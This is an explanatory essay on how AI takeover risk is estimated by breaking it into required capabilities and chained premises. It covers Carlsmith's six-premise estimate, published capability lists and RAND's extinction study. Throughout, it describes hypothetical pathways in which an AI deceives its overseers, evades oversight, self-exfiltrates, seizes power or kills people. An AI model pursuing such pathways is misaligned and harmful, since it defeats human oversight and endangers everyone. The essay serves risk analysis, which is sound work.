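# Breaking AI takeover into required capabilities, and whether the resulting risk estimates are valid

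## What it means to break takeover into required capabilities

In an artificial intelligence (AI) takeover, AI systems would gain power over humanity that humans did not grant and could not take back. This has never happened, so researchers cannot estimate its probability from past cases and tend to break the event into parts instead. Some list the abilities an AI system would need, such as raising money or persuading people to help it. Others write a series of claims that leads from the building of advanced AI to catastrophe, give each claim a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The results can look exact, such as a conclusion that an AI without a certain ability could not take over or that the risk is 5%. But people who agree on every fact about AI can still get very different figures, depending on how they define the event and combine the parts.

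### Takeover, extinction and gradual disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for itself, or where AI has made the world too complex for anyone to steer. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover more strictly. The systems must act egregiously against their developer's intentions, must not be controlled by any other human group, and must end up with effectively all power. Power that an AI system acquires by trading with people, in deals it largely keeps, does not count. Power that people handed over earlier can still make a takeover easier. In the scenario Bales sketches, AI systems are already part of armies and economies before they seize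 more power.

Bales also distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment". AI systems might dominate people, making them act as they otherwise would not, without any legitimate claim to do so. They might incapacitate people, leaving them without the means to find food and shelter and build a decent life. Or humanity might lose its say over the direction of civilisation, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. He concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. A list of required capabilities is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which form of disempowerment they are required for.

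An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. Redwood Research's notes put the chance of extinction, given a takeover, at about 25%, with an expected death toll of about half of all living people. An AI system might kill people in order to win, or as a by-product of industrial expansion afterwards. But keeping them alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a faint motive to spare them might be enough. These are one researcher's rough guesses, and a commenter on the notes thought such a motive much less likely. The distinction between takeover and extinction does not depend on these numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also makes it, since humanity could permanently lose its influence and still survive in material comfort.

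The choice of endpoint changes which arguments are reassuring. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, described his team's attempt to construct a scenario in which AI kills everyone. They judged that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. That is a good reason to doubt that nuclear war would cause extinction, but it offers little reassurance about takeover, since an AI system in command of those warheads would have enormous power over everyone without launching one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats the claim that a takeover would be a catastrophe as a separate premise, because someone could hold that the AI systems would make good use of the future.

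Humans might also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence because AI does their work more cheaply. For instance, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats such accounts as a new class of scenario, distinct from sudden takeover, and criticises two of them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this sort of over-reliance "passive" loss of control, as opposed to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. The two might end equally badly, but a capability list suits only the active kind, because in a gradual scenario no system has to deceive its monitors or copy itself. A useful list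 for gradual scenarios would consist of facts about markets and governments.

"Loss of control" is a looser term than takeover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed its definitions and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether people could regain control, and on whether the AI must be far beyond human intelligence or only sufficiently capable. Two percentages for "loss of control" may therefore refer to different events, even before anyone breaks those events into steps.

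### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues hold that a loss of control would require both, along with a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. For example, a customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud computing might run on the same model, but only the agent has an obvious opportunity to set up copies of itself. Stix and colleagues divide opportunity into the setting where people use the system, the resources it can reach, and the permissions it holds. They focus on these external factors because researchers still understand little about how capabilities and propensities contribute. Regulators have adopted part of this scheme. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Union's code treats a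 model's capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and its propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, as separate sources of risk.

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith divides propensity into the conditions that must hold before an AI system would choose to seek power. He groups these conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

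- **Agency.** The system must be able to plan, and planning must actually drive its behaviour; a language model could have the skill without using it to choose its output. It must hold to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also know enough about the world for routes to power to turn up among the options it considers.
- **Motivation.** The system must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to win power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack its way to more computing power, however useful that would be.
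- **Incentives.** By the system's own standards, seeking power must beat the best alternative. That depends on how good the alternative is, how much the system values the prize, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how bad failure would be, and how likely success is.

Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee wondering whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her technical skill is only one consideration, since she may also like her job, think theft is wrong, or fear prison.

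Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because such systems are useful. He is much less sure about the incentives. The classic argument for expecting power-seeking assumes an AI that could take over very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure, and if it has scruples about one route, it can pick another. If takeover would not be easy, the AI's other motives start to matter again. This makes it hard to score capability and propensity separately, because a more capable system is more likely to succeed, and a better chance of success gives it more reason to try.

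### Lists and chains

A capability list is a set of abilities that its author considers necessary for takeover, or at least relevant to it. The abilities are in no particular order and don't usually come with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues, for example, list seven, from deception to autonomous replication. A chain of premises is a sequence of steps that ends in the outcome, and it can include steps that are not abilities of the AI, such as a company's decision to deploy it. Carlsmith's 2021 report has six premises, from the feasibility of building the relevant systems to existential catastrophe. His probabilities for them multiplied to roughly 5% by 2070, and a year later he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

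A decomposition can be used to estimate the risk of takeover or to find out where people disagree about it, and it can serve one purpose while failing the other. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, they learn little by exchanging the two figures, but they have something to discuss once they discover that they differ mainly over how hard it is to give an AI acceptable goals. Carlsmith offers his probabilities mainly for the second purpose. He thinks they communicate his view and provoke useful disagreement better than a phrase like "significant risk" would, and he asks readers to hold them very lightly.

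Decomposition also helps people decide what to test and where to intervene. Bengio and colleagues report that most leading developers now evaluate new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control, and Carlsmith treats each prerequisite as a point where people could intervene to lower the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki value decomposition because listing the steps separately prevents people from presenting evidence for one step, such as a high score on a reasoning test, as evidence for the whole path to disaster. These uses don't require a reliable final probability. Vermeer's team doubted that probability forecasts helped policymakers much and asked instead what an AI would need.

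### Necessary, sufficient and merely helpful

A condition is necessary for takeover if takeover cannot happen without it, and sufficient if takeover follows whenever it holds. Many of the capabilities people list are only helpful, meaning that they make takeover more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient. Skill at persuasion might be necessary for an AI system that depends on human accomplices but only helpful for one that controls factories and weapons directly.

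Authors do not always make the same kind of claim for their lists. Vermeer concluded that four things are each necessary for an AI to wipe out humanity. One of the four, having extinction as an objective, is a propensity rather than an ability. Bengio and colleagues claim much less, calling their selection non-exhaustive and saying that experts do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities would be needed. Sienicki and Sienicki say the properties in their own scheme are "neither a universal checklist nor sufficient conditions for catastrophe."

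If an ability is necessary for takeover, an AI without it cannot take over, and a reliable test showing its absence would rule out takeover for as long as the result held. If the ability is only helpful, its absence lowers the risk, but the list of capabilities does not show by how much. A pathway is a set of capabilities and events that together suffice for takeover, and an ability can be necessary for one pathway but irrelevant to another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway. Any conclusion about the total risk still requires examining the alternative pathways.

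### The chain rule

The mathematics behind a chain of premises is short. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiply both sides by P(A), and the probability of both events is P(A) × P(B given A). Now treat "A and B" as a single event and bring in C by the same step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

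This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of events. It is exact and follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, provided the events being conditioned on have a nonzero probability. The events do not need to be independent, and they can be taken in any order. If the resulting estimate of takeover risk is wrong, either one of the input probabilities is wrong or the product is the probability of something other than takeover.

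It is easy to use P(B) by mistake where the rule requires P(B given A). The two are equal only when A and B are independent, meaning that learning that A is true does not change the probability of B. Carlsmith's report guards against this mistake by stating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as unconditional claims and tells readers that he has done so. The unconditional version is adequate for checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but anyone who gave each claim a probability and multiplied them would be assuming independence, perhaps without noticing.

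The other error is to treat the product as the probability of takeover. The chain rule gives the probability that all the steps happen. If every step is necessary for takeover but together they are not sufficient, the product is an upper bound on the probability of takeover. If the steps are jointly sufficient but takeover could also happen another way, the product is a lower bound. The two probabilities are equal only when the steps are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Carlsmith says his estimates are lower bounds, because a catastrophe of the kind he describes could occur even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise.

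### Four capabilities at 50% each

Suppose that an AI system needs four things in order to take over. It must acquire resources such as money and computing power. It must persuade people to help it, or at least not to stop it. It must manage self-exfiltration, which means copying itself to computers its developer does not control. And it must coordinate with other AI systems, or with its own copies. A forecaster thinks it as likely as not that AI will achieve each of these by some given date, and so assigns 50% to each. She treats the four as independent and all of them as required. She also supposes that a system with all four would have the motive and the opportunity to use them, and would succeed. Her estimate is

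0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5<sup>4</sup> = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

Out of 1,600 equally likely futures, 800 contain an AI that can acquire the resources. In 400 of those it can also persuade people, in 200 it can escape as well, and in 100 it has all four capabilities. These numbers are invented and are not estimates for real systems.

Her answer is still strange, because she was undecided about each question but ended up almost 94% confident that there will be no takeover. If the four really are separate requirements and an AI must meet all of them, she is right to be confident, and a colleague who simply gave takeover a 50% probability has overlooked how many things would have to go right for the AI. Her figure is a conjunctive estimate, the product of the probabilities of steps that must all happen. Her colleague's is a direct estimate, a probability given to the outcome without dividing it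 into steps.

Carlsmith lists several ways in which a figure like hers could be too low. When people estimate the probability of a step, they may not fully assume that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, in which case every extra step lowers the result. The outcome may also happen without some of the steps. But he adds that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to be true at once, and that some outcomes really do depend on many conditions. A low product therefore doesn't prove that there was a mistake, and the question to test is whether estimates of AI takeover made in this way are systematically too low.

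## Capability lists and whether each item is required

The forecaster who gave four capabilities a 50% chance each never asked whether an AI system needs all four. If a system could take over without self-exfiltration, perhaps because its developer already runs it on computers all over the world, only three conditions remain and her estimate doubles to 12.5%. Published capability lists usually describe each ability and how it could help an AI, but they seldom address whether an AI could take over without it.

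### The main lists

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "cognitive superpowers" that could bring an AI system power: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He thought a system that was good enough at intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five, so it would not have to start with all six.

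Toby Shevlane and colleagues drew up a more practical list in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), to help developers decide what to test. It includes long-horizon planning, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, manipulating people, and acquiring weapons. It also includes self-proliferation, in which a model spreads copies of itself, and situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. The paper covers people misusing a model as well as the model acting on its own, so some of these abilities matter for reasons that have little to do with takeover.

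Bengio and colleagues name seven capabilities, which overlap with these. The seven are deception, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, autonomous replication and adaptation, "theory of mind" (the ability to infer what people believe and want), and "agentic capabilities" (the ability to act autonomously, carry out plans and use tools despite obstacles). The definitions refer only to a system's outputs and their effects, so a system can count as deceptive whether or not it is conscious.

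Bengio and colleagues present the seven only as a selection of relevant capabilities, but they also write that, to cause a loss of control, AI systems would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and prevent people from taking countermeasures. Many of the seven capabilities are only possible ways of doing these things. For instance, theory of mind might help a system hide its behaviour from its overseers, but so might deleting a log file. The list also leaves out abilities that the surrounding text mentions, such as using cyberattacks to stop people from regaining control. Some researchers would add the ability to earn or seize money and computing power, and the ability to do AI research.

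Even the number of broad requirements has changed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed two "key requirements" for loss of control: far greater capabilities, and the use of those capabilities to undermine control. A year later, Bengio and colleagues listed three, adding a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. An AI system needs an opportunity in either case, so whether it is listed as a separate requirement depends on what the writers take for granted.

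In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties: agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, situational awareness, strategic deception, self-preservation, goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended). They write in their summary that all eight are necessary for loss of control according to threat models, but in their introduction they write only that the eight contribute to it.

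The difference affects how to read the results. Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as "weakly plausible" but situational awareness as "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, so the two ratings don't contradict each other. But if situational awareness were necessary, evidence against it would also be evidence against loss of control, and the overall rating should reflect that. They acknowledge that they did not model how the properties work together.

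The case that goal misgeneralisation is required is even weaker. It occurs when a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. But Bengio and colleagues also describe another way for a model to acquire unintended goals, in which developers give it an imperfect measure of what they want and it learns to satisfy the measure. An AI could end up with dangerous goals by either route, so neither is required.

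TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards a possible takeover, uses eight of the capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues' list and assigns them to four scenarios. AI takes over with weapons of mass destruction, by persuasion and manipulation, by improving itself, or through collusion among AI systems in powerful positions. The weapons and persuasion scenarios share at least situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. TakeOverBench lists only three capabilities for the collusion scenario (long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy) and only one, AI development, for the self-improvement scenario.

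TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* describes the listed capabilities as "required" and claims that takeovers of this kind become possible once AI systems have them. It therefore treats the capabilities as necessary within this scenario and sufficient to make such a takeover possible, but does not claim that they are sufficient to make it happen.

Vermeer's team at RAND made the strictest claim of all, that an AI lacking any one of four things could not wipe out humanity.

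| List | Items | Outcome | What the authors claim for the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Six cognitive superpowers | An AI system gaining power | Relevance; one of them could supply the rest |
| Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Capabilities such as cyber-offence, political strategy and self-proliferation | Extreme harm, including through misuse | Relevance |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Seven capabilities, such as deception and persuasion | Active loss of control | Relevance; necessity only for broader tasks, such as evading oversight |
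| Uuk and colleagues (2026) | Eight properties, some of them propensities | Loss of control to power-seeking AI | Necessity in the summary, relevance in the introduction |
| TakeOverBench | A separate set for each of four scenarios | Takeover | Necessity within a scenario; as a set, sufficiency for that scenario to be possible |
| RAND extinction study (2025) | Four requirements, one of them an objective | Human extinction | Necessity of each |

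### Required for one pathway or for all of them

Different pathways to AI takeover may require different capabilities. A capability is necessary for takeover only if every pathway requires it, and relevant if at least one does. Most capability lists include every capability that is relevant to the pathways considered, whether or not it is necessary. A reader who assumes that every item is necessary will conclude that an AI lacking one of them is safe, even though it may still be able to take over by a pathway that doesn't require that capability.

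TakeOverBench lists the capabilities required for each of four takeover scenarios. The only one listed for self-improvement is AI development, which is not among the three listed for collusion. No capability is therefore on all four lists, which, taken at face value, implies that none of them is necessary for takeover in general.

Someone could object that an AI system which had improved itself enough to take over would surely be able to plan by then. TakeOverBench seems to support this, since it describes repeated self-improvement leading to autonomy, resources and influence. The objection is a good one, and it shows that "required" is ambiguous. The self-improvement list describes what a system needs at the start of the scenario. A list of what it needs at the moment it takes power would be longer, and might well overlap with the other lists. A developer deciding whether to release a model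 needs to know both what the model can do today and what it could acquire later.

Each new takeover pathway can remove capabilities from the set that all known pathways share, but can never add any. Calling a capability necessary therefore means claiming that nobody will ever find a pathway without it. Examining a few scenarios cannot establish this. A general argument would, for example that any AI will fail if its overseers can see its plans and switch it off. Such arguments tend to support broad requirements, such as not being stopped, better than they support specific skills.

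### Unsettled parts and thresholds

Even if everyone agreed on the names of the necessary capabilities, they would still have to agree on what each one consists of and how much of it an AI needs. Stix and colleagues do not discuss either question in their "playbook" for preparing against loss of control, and they decline to estimate how likely any specific capability is to lead to it. Bengio and colleagues report that it is hard to say at what level a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that mitigation should be mandatory, and that even an agreed level might mislead, because capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand.

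Whether takeover requires persuasion depends on what the term means. It could mean writing one convincing message to a stranger, or keeping up a false identity for months with an official who has reasons for suspicion. A system's success at the first is weak evidence that it can do the second, so a single entry on a list may stand for several abilities. The threshold matters just as much. If "persuasion" means being able to get someone to do something by asking, it may well be necessary for many pathways, but AI systems passed that level long ago. If it means being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, perhaps no system can do it, but it is hard to believe that takeover requires it. The claim that persuasion is necessary is therefore most plausible when it refers to an ability AI systems already have, so it offers no reassurance.

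Stix and colleagues advise concentrating on external factors, such as a system's permissions. This is sensible for someone who has to act before researchers settle the list of capabilities, but it doesn't remove the need to understand them. Stix and colleagues also warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate its users into giving it more resources and permissions. How well an external limit holds then depends partly on how persuasive the system is, so the question of capability thresholds remains.

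They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Because this concept covers the whole situation and does not depend on a fixed list of capabilities, it is more accurate than a list but also much harder to test for.

### RAND's study of extinction

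At RAND, Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their starting hypothesis was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so a single such scenario would refute it. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. They looked for ways an AI could use nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three dangers that people commonly regard as existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, at length.

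The nuclear weapons case came closest to confirming the hypothesis. The team considered a government giving AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI taking unauthorised control. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. People live in too many places for warheads to hit them all. Even strikes on the areas with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

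The team could neither establish that pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. If the minimum is 5,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of eight billion people. He thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost that lethal to those it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI would have to find and kill these people by some other means.

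The third scenario went against the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report describes this as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

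The team drew four requirements from the three cases. The AI must have the objective of causing extinction. It must control, or be connected to, the physical systems that do the killing, such as chemical plants. It must be able to keep operating without people to maintain it. And it must be able to persuade or deceive people, so that some help it and none discover the plan in time. Vermeer concludes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

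The team's own scenarios do not support all four requirements equally. According to The Sociable, geoengineering required at least the objective, the ability to organise large-scale chemical production, and the ability to hide what was going on. This list does not include survival without human maintainers. The pathogen scenario required the objective, survival without maintainers, and a reliable way of acting in the physical world, through either human help or capable robots. The combined list thus looks more like a union of the scenarios' requirements than a set they all share.

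Studying the dangers one at a time may also have made extinction look harder than it is. The team recognised that a capable adversary might combine methods. A pathogen less than 99% lethal might still lead to extinction if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres, even if those weapons could not cause extinction by themselves. A much smaller human population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, which could kill the last survivors without anyone having to hunt them down. These combinations require more of an AI in some ways, such as access to two kinds of weapon, and less in others.

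### If an AI already had control

Critics object to the study's starting point. They argue that an AI could take control first and, if it wanted people dead, kill them afterwards by any method and at any speed. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build a weapon under a false pretext. People who seize a territory rarely kill everyone in it. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, the Dutch army surrendered, and a country of about nine million people came under occupation. The bombing was not the only reason for the surrender, since the German army was already deep inside the country, but the attackers did not have to destroy the population to defeat it.

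One answer to the critics is that they are addressing a different question. RAND chose extinction as its endpoint and never suggested that an AI-launched nuclear war would be tolerable. Also, 12,000 warheads would produce the same amount of ash whether humans or an AI controlled them.

The answer fairly defends the study's scope, but most of the obstacles the team found were non-physical: isolated communities, international monitoring, and the collapse of the infrastructure that AI depends on. An AI that governed the world could prevent communities from isolating themselves, would face no international monitoring, and could manufacture more weapons and take decades to build machines that maintained other machines. The critics are right that control would make the remaining requirements much easier to meet, but it would not supply the objective. Once an AI has taken over, whether people survive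 depends less on its abilities than on its goals, as Redwood Research's notes also assume.

This changes the meaning of RAND's conclusion without refuting it. An AI that needs human maintainers cannot expect to succeed if it tries to kill everyone today. But if it can take over today, it may later acquire the ability to operate without them. An AI's lack of a capability required for extinction is therefore reassuring only if people will still be able to stop the AI from acquiring it.

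The two sides also disagree about who has to produce a scenario. Critics ask why an AI much cleverer than the researchers would limit itself to the three methods they thought of. The reply is that any AI has a limited set of tools, and that people who believe in a fourth method should describe it. This reply has some force against someone who thinks extinction is likely, because the possibility of an unknown method is weak evidence that one exists. It is less effective as a defence of the four requirements, because the claim that every successful attempt must meet them applies to all methods, including those that nobody has described.

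### Looking for cases without each requirement

The team required an extinction objective because none of its scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for the three scenarios, since producing and concealing hundreds of megatons of greenhouse gas would have to be deliberate. But people could also die as a side effect of an AI's industrial expansion, as Redwood Research's notes suggest. An AI could cover the Earth with factories and power stations without wanting anyone dead, if it were powerful enough to overcome resistance and willing to let people die. So extinction may not require an extinction objective.

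Takeover does not require an intent to harm people, because an AI might seize power while intending to treat them well. It does seem to require something that directs the AI towards power. This could be the AI's own goal or, as Bengio and colleagues note, an instruction from someone who is malicious or who believes that reducing human control is desirable. Stix and colleagues think a malfunction could cause a loss of control without any misalignment. This could be catastrophic, but it is not a takeover in the sense used here unless the system gains and holds power.

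Extinction is harder to imagine without any physical reach, because something physical has to kill people. But the AI need not operate the machinery itself. The RAND team allowed that human assistants could do the physical work of a pathogen attack. The AI also need not create its physical reach through its own efforts. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that a single software update could make millions of robots serve AI-enabled adversaries. People would have bought those robots for ordinary reasons, and testing the AI beforehand would not have revealed how much physical reach it would gain. RAND also expects robots to bring more benefit than risk in most contexts, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if properly applied.

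An AI system could take over without direct connections to machines. If ministers and generals always did what it advised, it would have enormous power while producing only text. This is close to TakeOverBench's persuasion scenario. The system would still depend on people who can enforce decisions, such as soldiers and police officers, so some physical reach is necessary in a loose sense, but RAND's more specific requirement, the ability to integrate with key physical systems, is not.

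The requirement to survive without human maintainers is the weakest of the four. Vermeer argues that to cause extinction, an AI would have to take further action after society collapsed. This fits the pathogen scenario, where survivors would be hiding in remote places, but not the greenhouse gases, which would go on heating the planet for centuries after the last data centre lost power. An AI that did not care about its own survival could release them and then stop working. It might need to keep working if people could otherwise save themselves by building sealed shelters or removing the gases, but that depends on how well people could adapt, and Vermeer estimates that nowhere habitable would remain.

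To take over, an AI does not need to be able to do without human workers. Human rulers depend on farmers, engineers and doctors, and an AI could depend on the people who run its power stations. That dependence would give it a reason to keep them alive, but it would also give them some leverage, since they could threaten to cut the power. A takeover is by definition something that people cannot reverse, so the AI would still need a way to keep its maintainers at work, whether through wages, threats or their inability to organise.

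The ability to persuade people and hide from them looks essential while people can still stop the AI. An AI that had already taken over would need it less, because discovery would no longer threaten the plan. An AI might also need little of it before a takeover. For example, if AI systems already formed a large part of several armies, as in the scenario Bales sketches, they might be able to act openly and win.

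Armies would not deploy such systems without believing them to be loyal, and often that belief would result from earlier deception by the AI. But generals could also form it without being deceived, because their tests were poor or because they feared that a rival would deploy first. A system might also become disloyal only after deployment, and so have had nothing to hide when people examined it. If the requirement means only that nobody stopped the AI in time, every successful takeover meets it, and testing an AI's skill at deception cannot show that a takeover would fail to meet it.

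## How Carlsmith's six premises become a probability

Even with an accurate list of the capabilities required, estimating the probability of takeover also means judging whether people will build systems with those capabilities, whether the systems will seek power, and whether anyone will stop them. Carlsmith's 2021 report combines these questions in one calculation of the risk by 2070, and other people have since repeated the calculation with their own numbers.

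The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve its objectives, and it understands with reasonable accuracy what it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

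| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
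| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

On these numbers there is a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and in 60% of those cases humanity keeps or regains at least some of its power.

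The timelines figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He does not argue for it in the report, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own.

Carlsmith's 80% is the probability that there will be incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness. This is narrower than the chance that anyone will try to build them. If people want tables, and flammable tables are the most efficient to make, there are incentives to make flammable tables, although nobody wants a table that burns. Similarly, companies that only want certain work done might find that systems with these properties are the best way to get it done. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that they won't, because collections of specialised systems could do the work without either property.

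Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only 40% because the premise compares how hard it is to build a safe system with how hard it is to build a dangerous one that still looks attractive to deploy. He thinks it would be very hard to build a powerful system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances, but developers need only one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and they may be able to limit both those circumstances and its abilities. Training strongly against any power-seeking they can observe might also help a lot. A dangerous system could look attractive by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behaviour. The system would have to care about being deployed, benefit enough from it, and avoid getting caught by people looking for such deception. It could also look attractive for more ordinary reasons, such as being very profitable while its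 owners overestimate their control over it.

Carlsmith assigns a 65% probability to high-impact failures if incentives are strong and safe systems are much harder to build, because people are then probably building tempting, dangerous ones. Such failures would together cause over a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. His main reason for doubt is that smaller failures should come first and give people time to respond. He says he hasn't thought much about the 95% he assigns to catastrophe.

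### Where capabilities enter the calculation

Most of the abilities on a capability list bear mainly on the disempowerment premise. The timelines premise also sets a capability threshold, but a system could meet it through excellent engineering even if it were very bad at persuasion. Deception matters for alignment difficulty, and limited abilities are among Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that failures will cause a trillion dollars in damage. The disempowerment premise covers the step from a disaster of that size to a permanent loss of human power, which depends on whether AI systems can defeat people who are trying to stop them. Carlsmith describes several ways they might do so.

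He gives this premise 40%, and much of his discussion is about how people would respond. He can imagine AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and people containing the damage each time. Such incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or outright bans. He notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, and that people have refrained from cloning humans largely for ethical reasons. More recent forecasts suggest that governments may well act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Holding back a product is much easier than recovering control of one that is already seizing power, so these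 forecasts support only the early part of Carlsmith's story.

These corrections could fail for several reasons. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from their failures. Safe systems might cost more or perform worse, putting cautious developers at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment, until it judged that openly seeking power was worth the risk.

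So a test of AI capabilities can inform only part of the 40%. The premise also covers power-seeking by many systems in aggregate, so no single system needs every ability on a list. Even an AI that people cannot defeat might not satisfy the premise. Carlsmith imagines one with so many backup copies that destroying them all would require something as extreme as shutting down the internet. If people chose to share power with it instead, humanity would not be fully disempowered, although he thinks the situation would already be dire and perhaps unstable.

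If new evidence changed only this premise, halving its 40% probability would halve the overall estimate to 2.6%. Certainty that AI systems would win would raise the estimate only to 12.8%, because Carlsmith's other premises make a contest unlikely.

### How much weight the 5% can bear

The biases that Carlsmith warns of, such as a reluctance to give very high probabilities, could have affected his own 5% estimate. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder than misalignment, and 20% to deployed systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as before. The 35% is lower than the earlier 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. He also restated the argument in terms of things going well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding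 catastrophe. This agreement is only weak evidence that the six-premise structure didn't bias his estimate, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions. A better check would use people who had never seen the long version.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate because some catastrophes would not satisfy all six premises. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy, or a system without all three APS properties might seek power anyway. He also gives two reasons to suspect that he is too worried. The whole story strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong. Also, the people he talks to most about AI risk already worry about it. He tried to allow for these doubts in his numbers,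 but only hazily.

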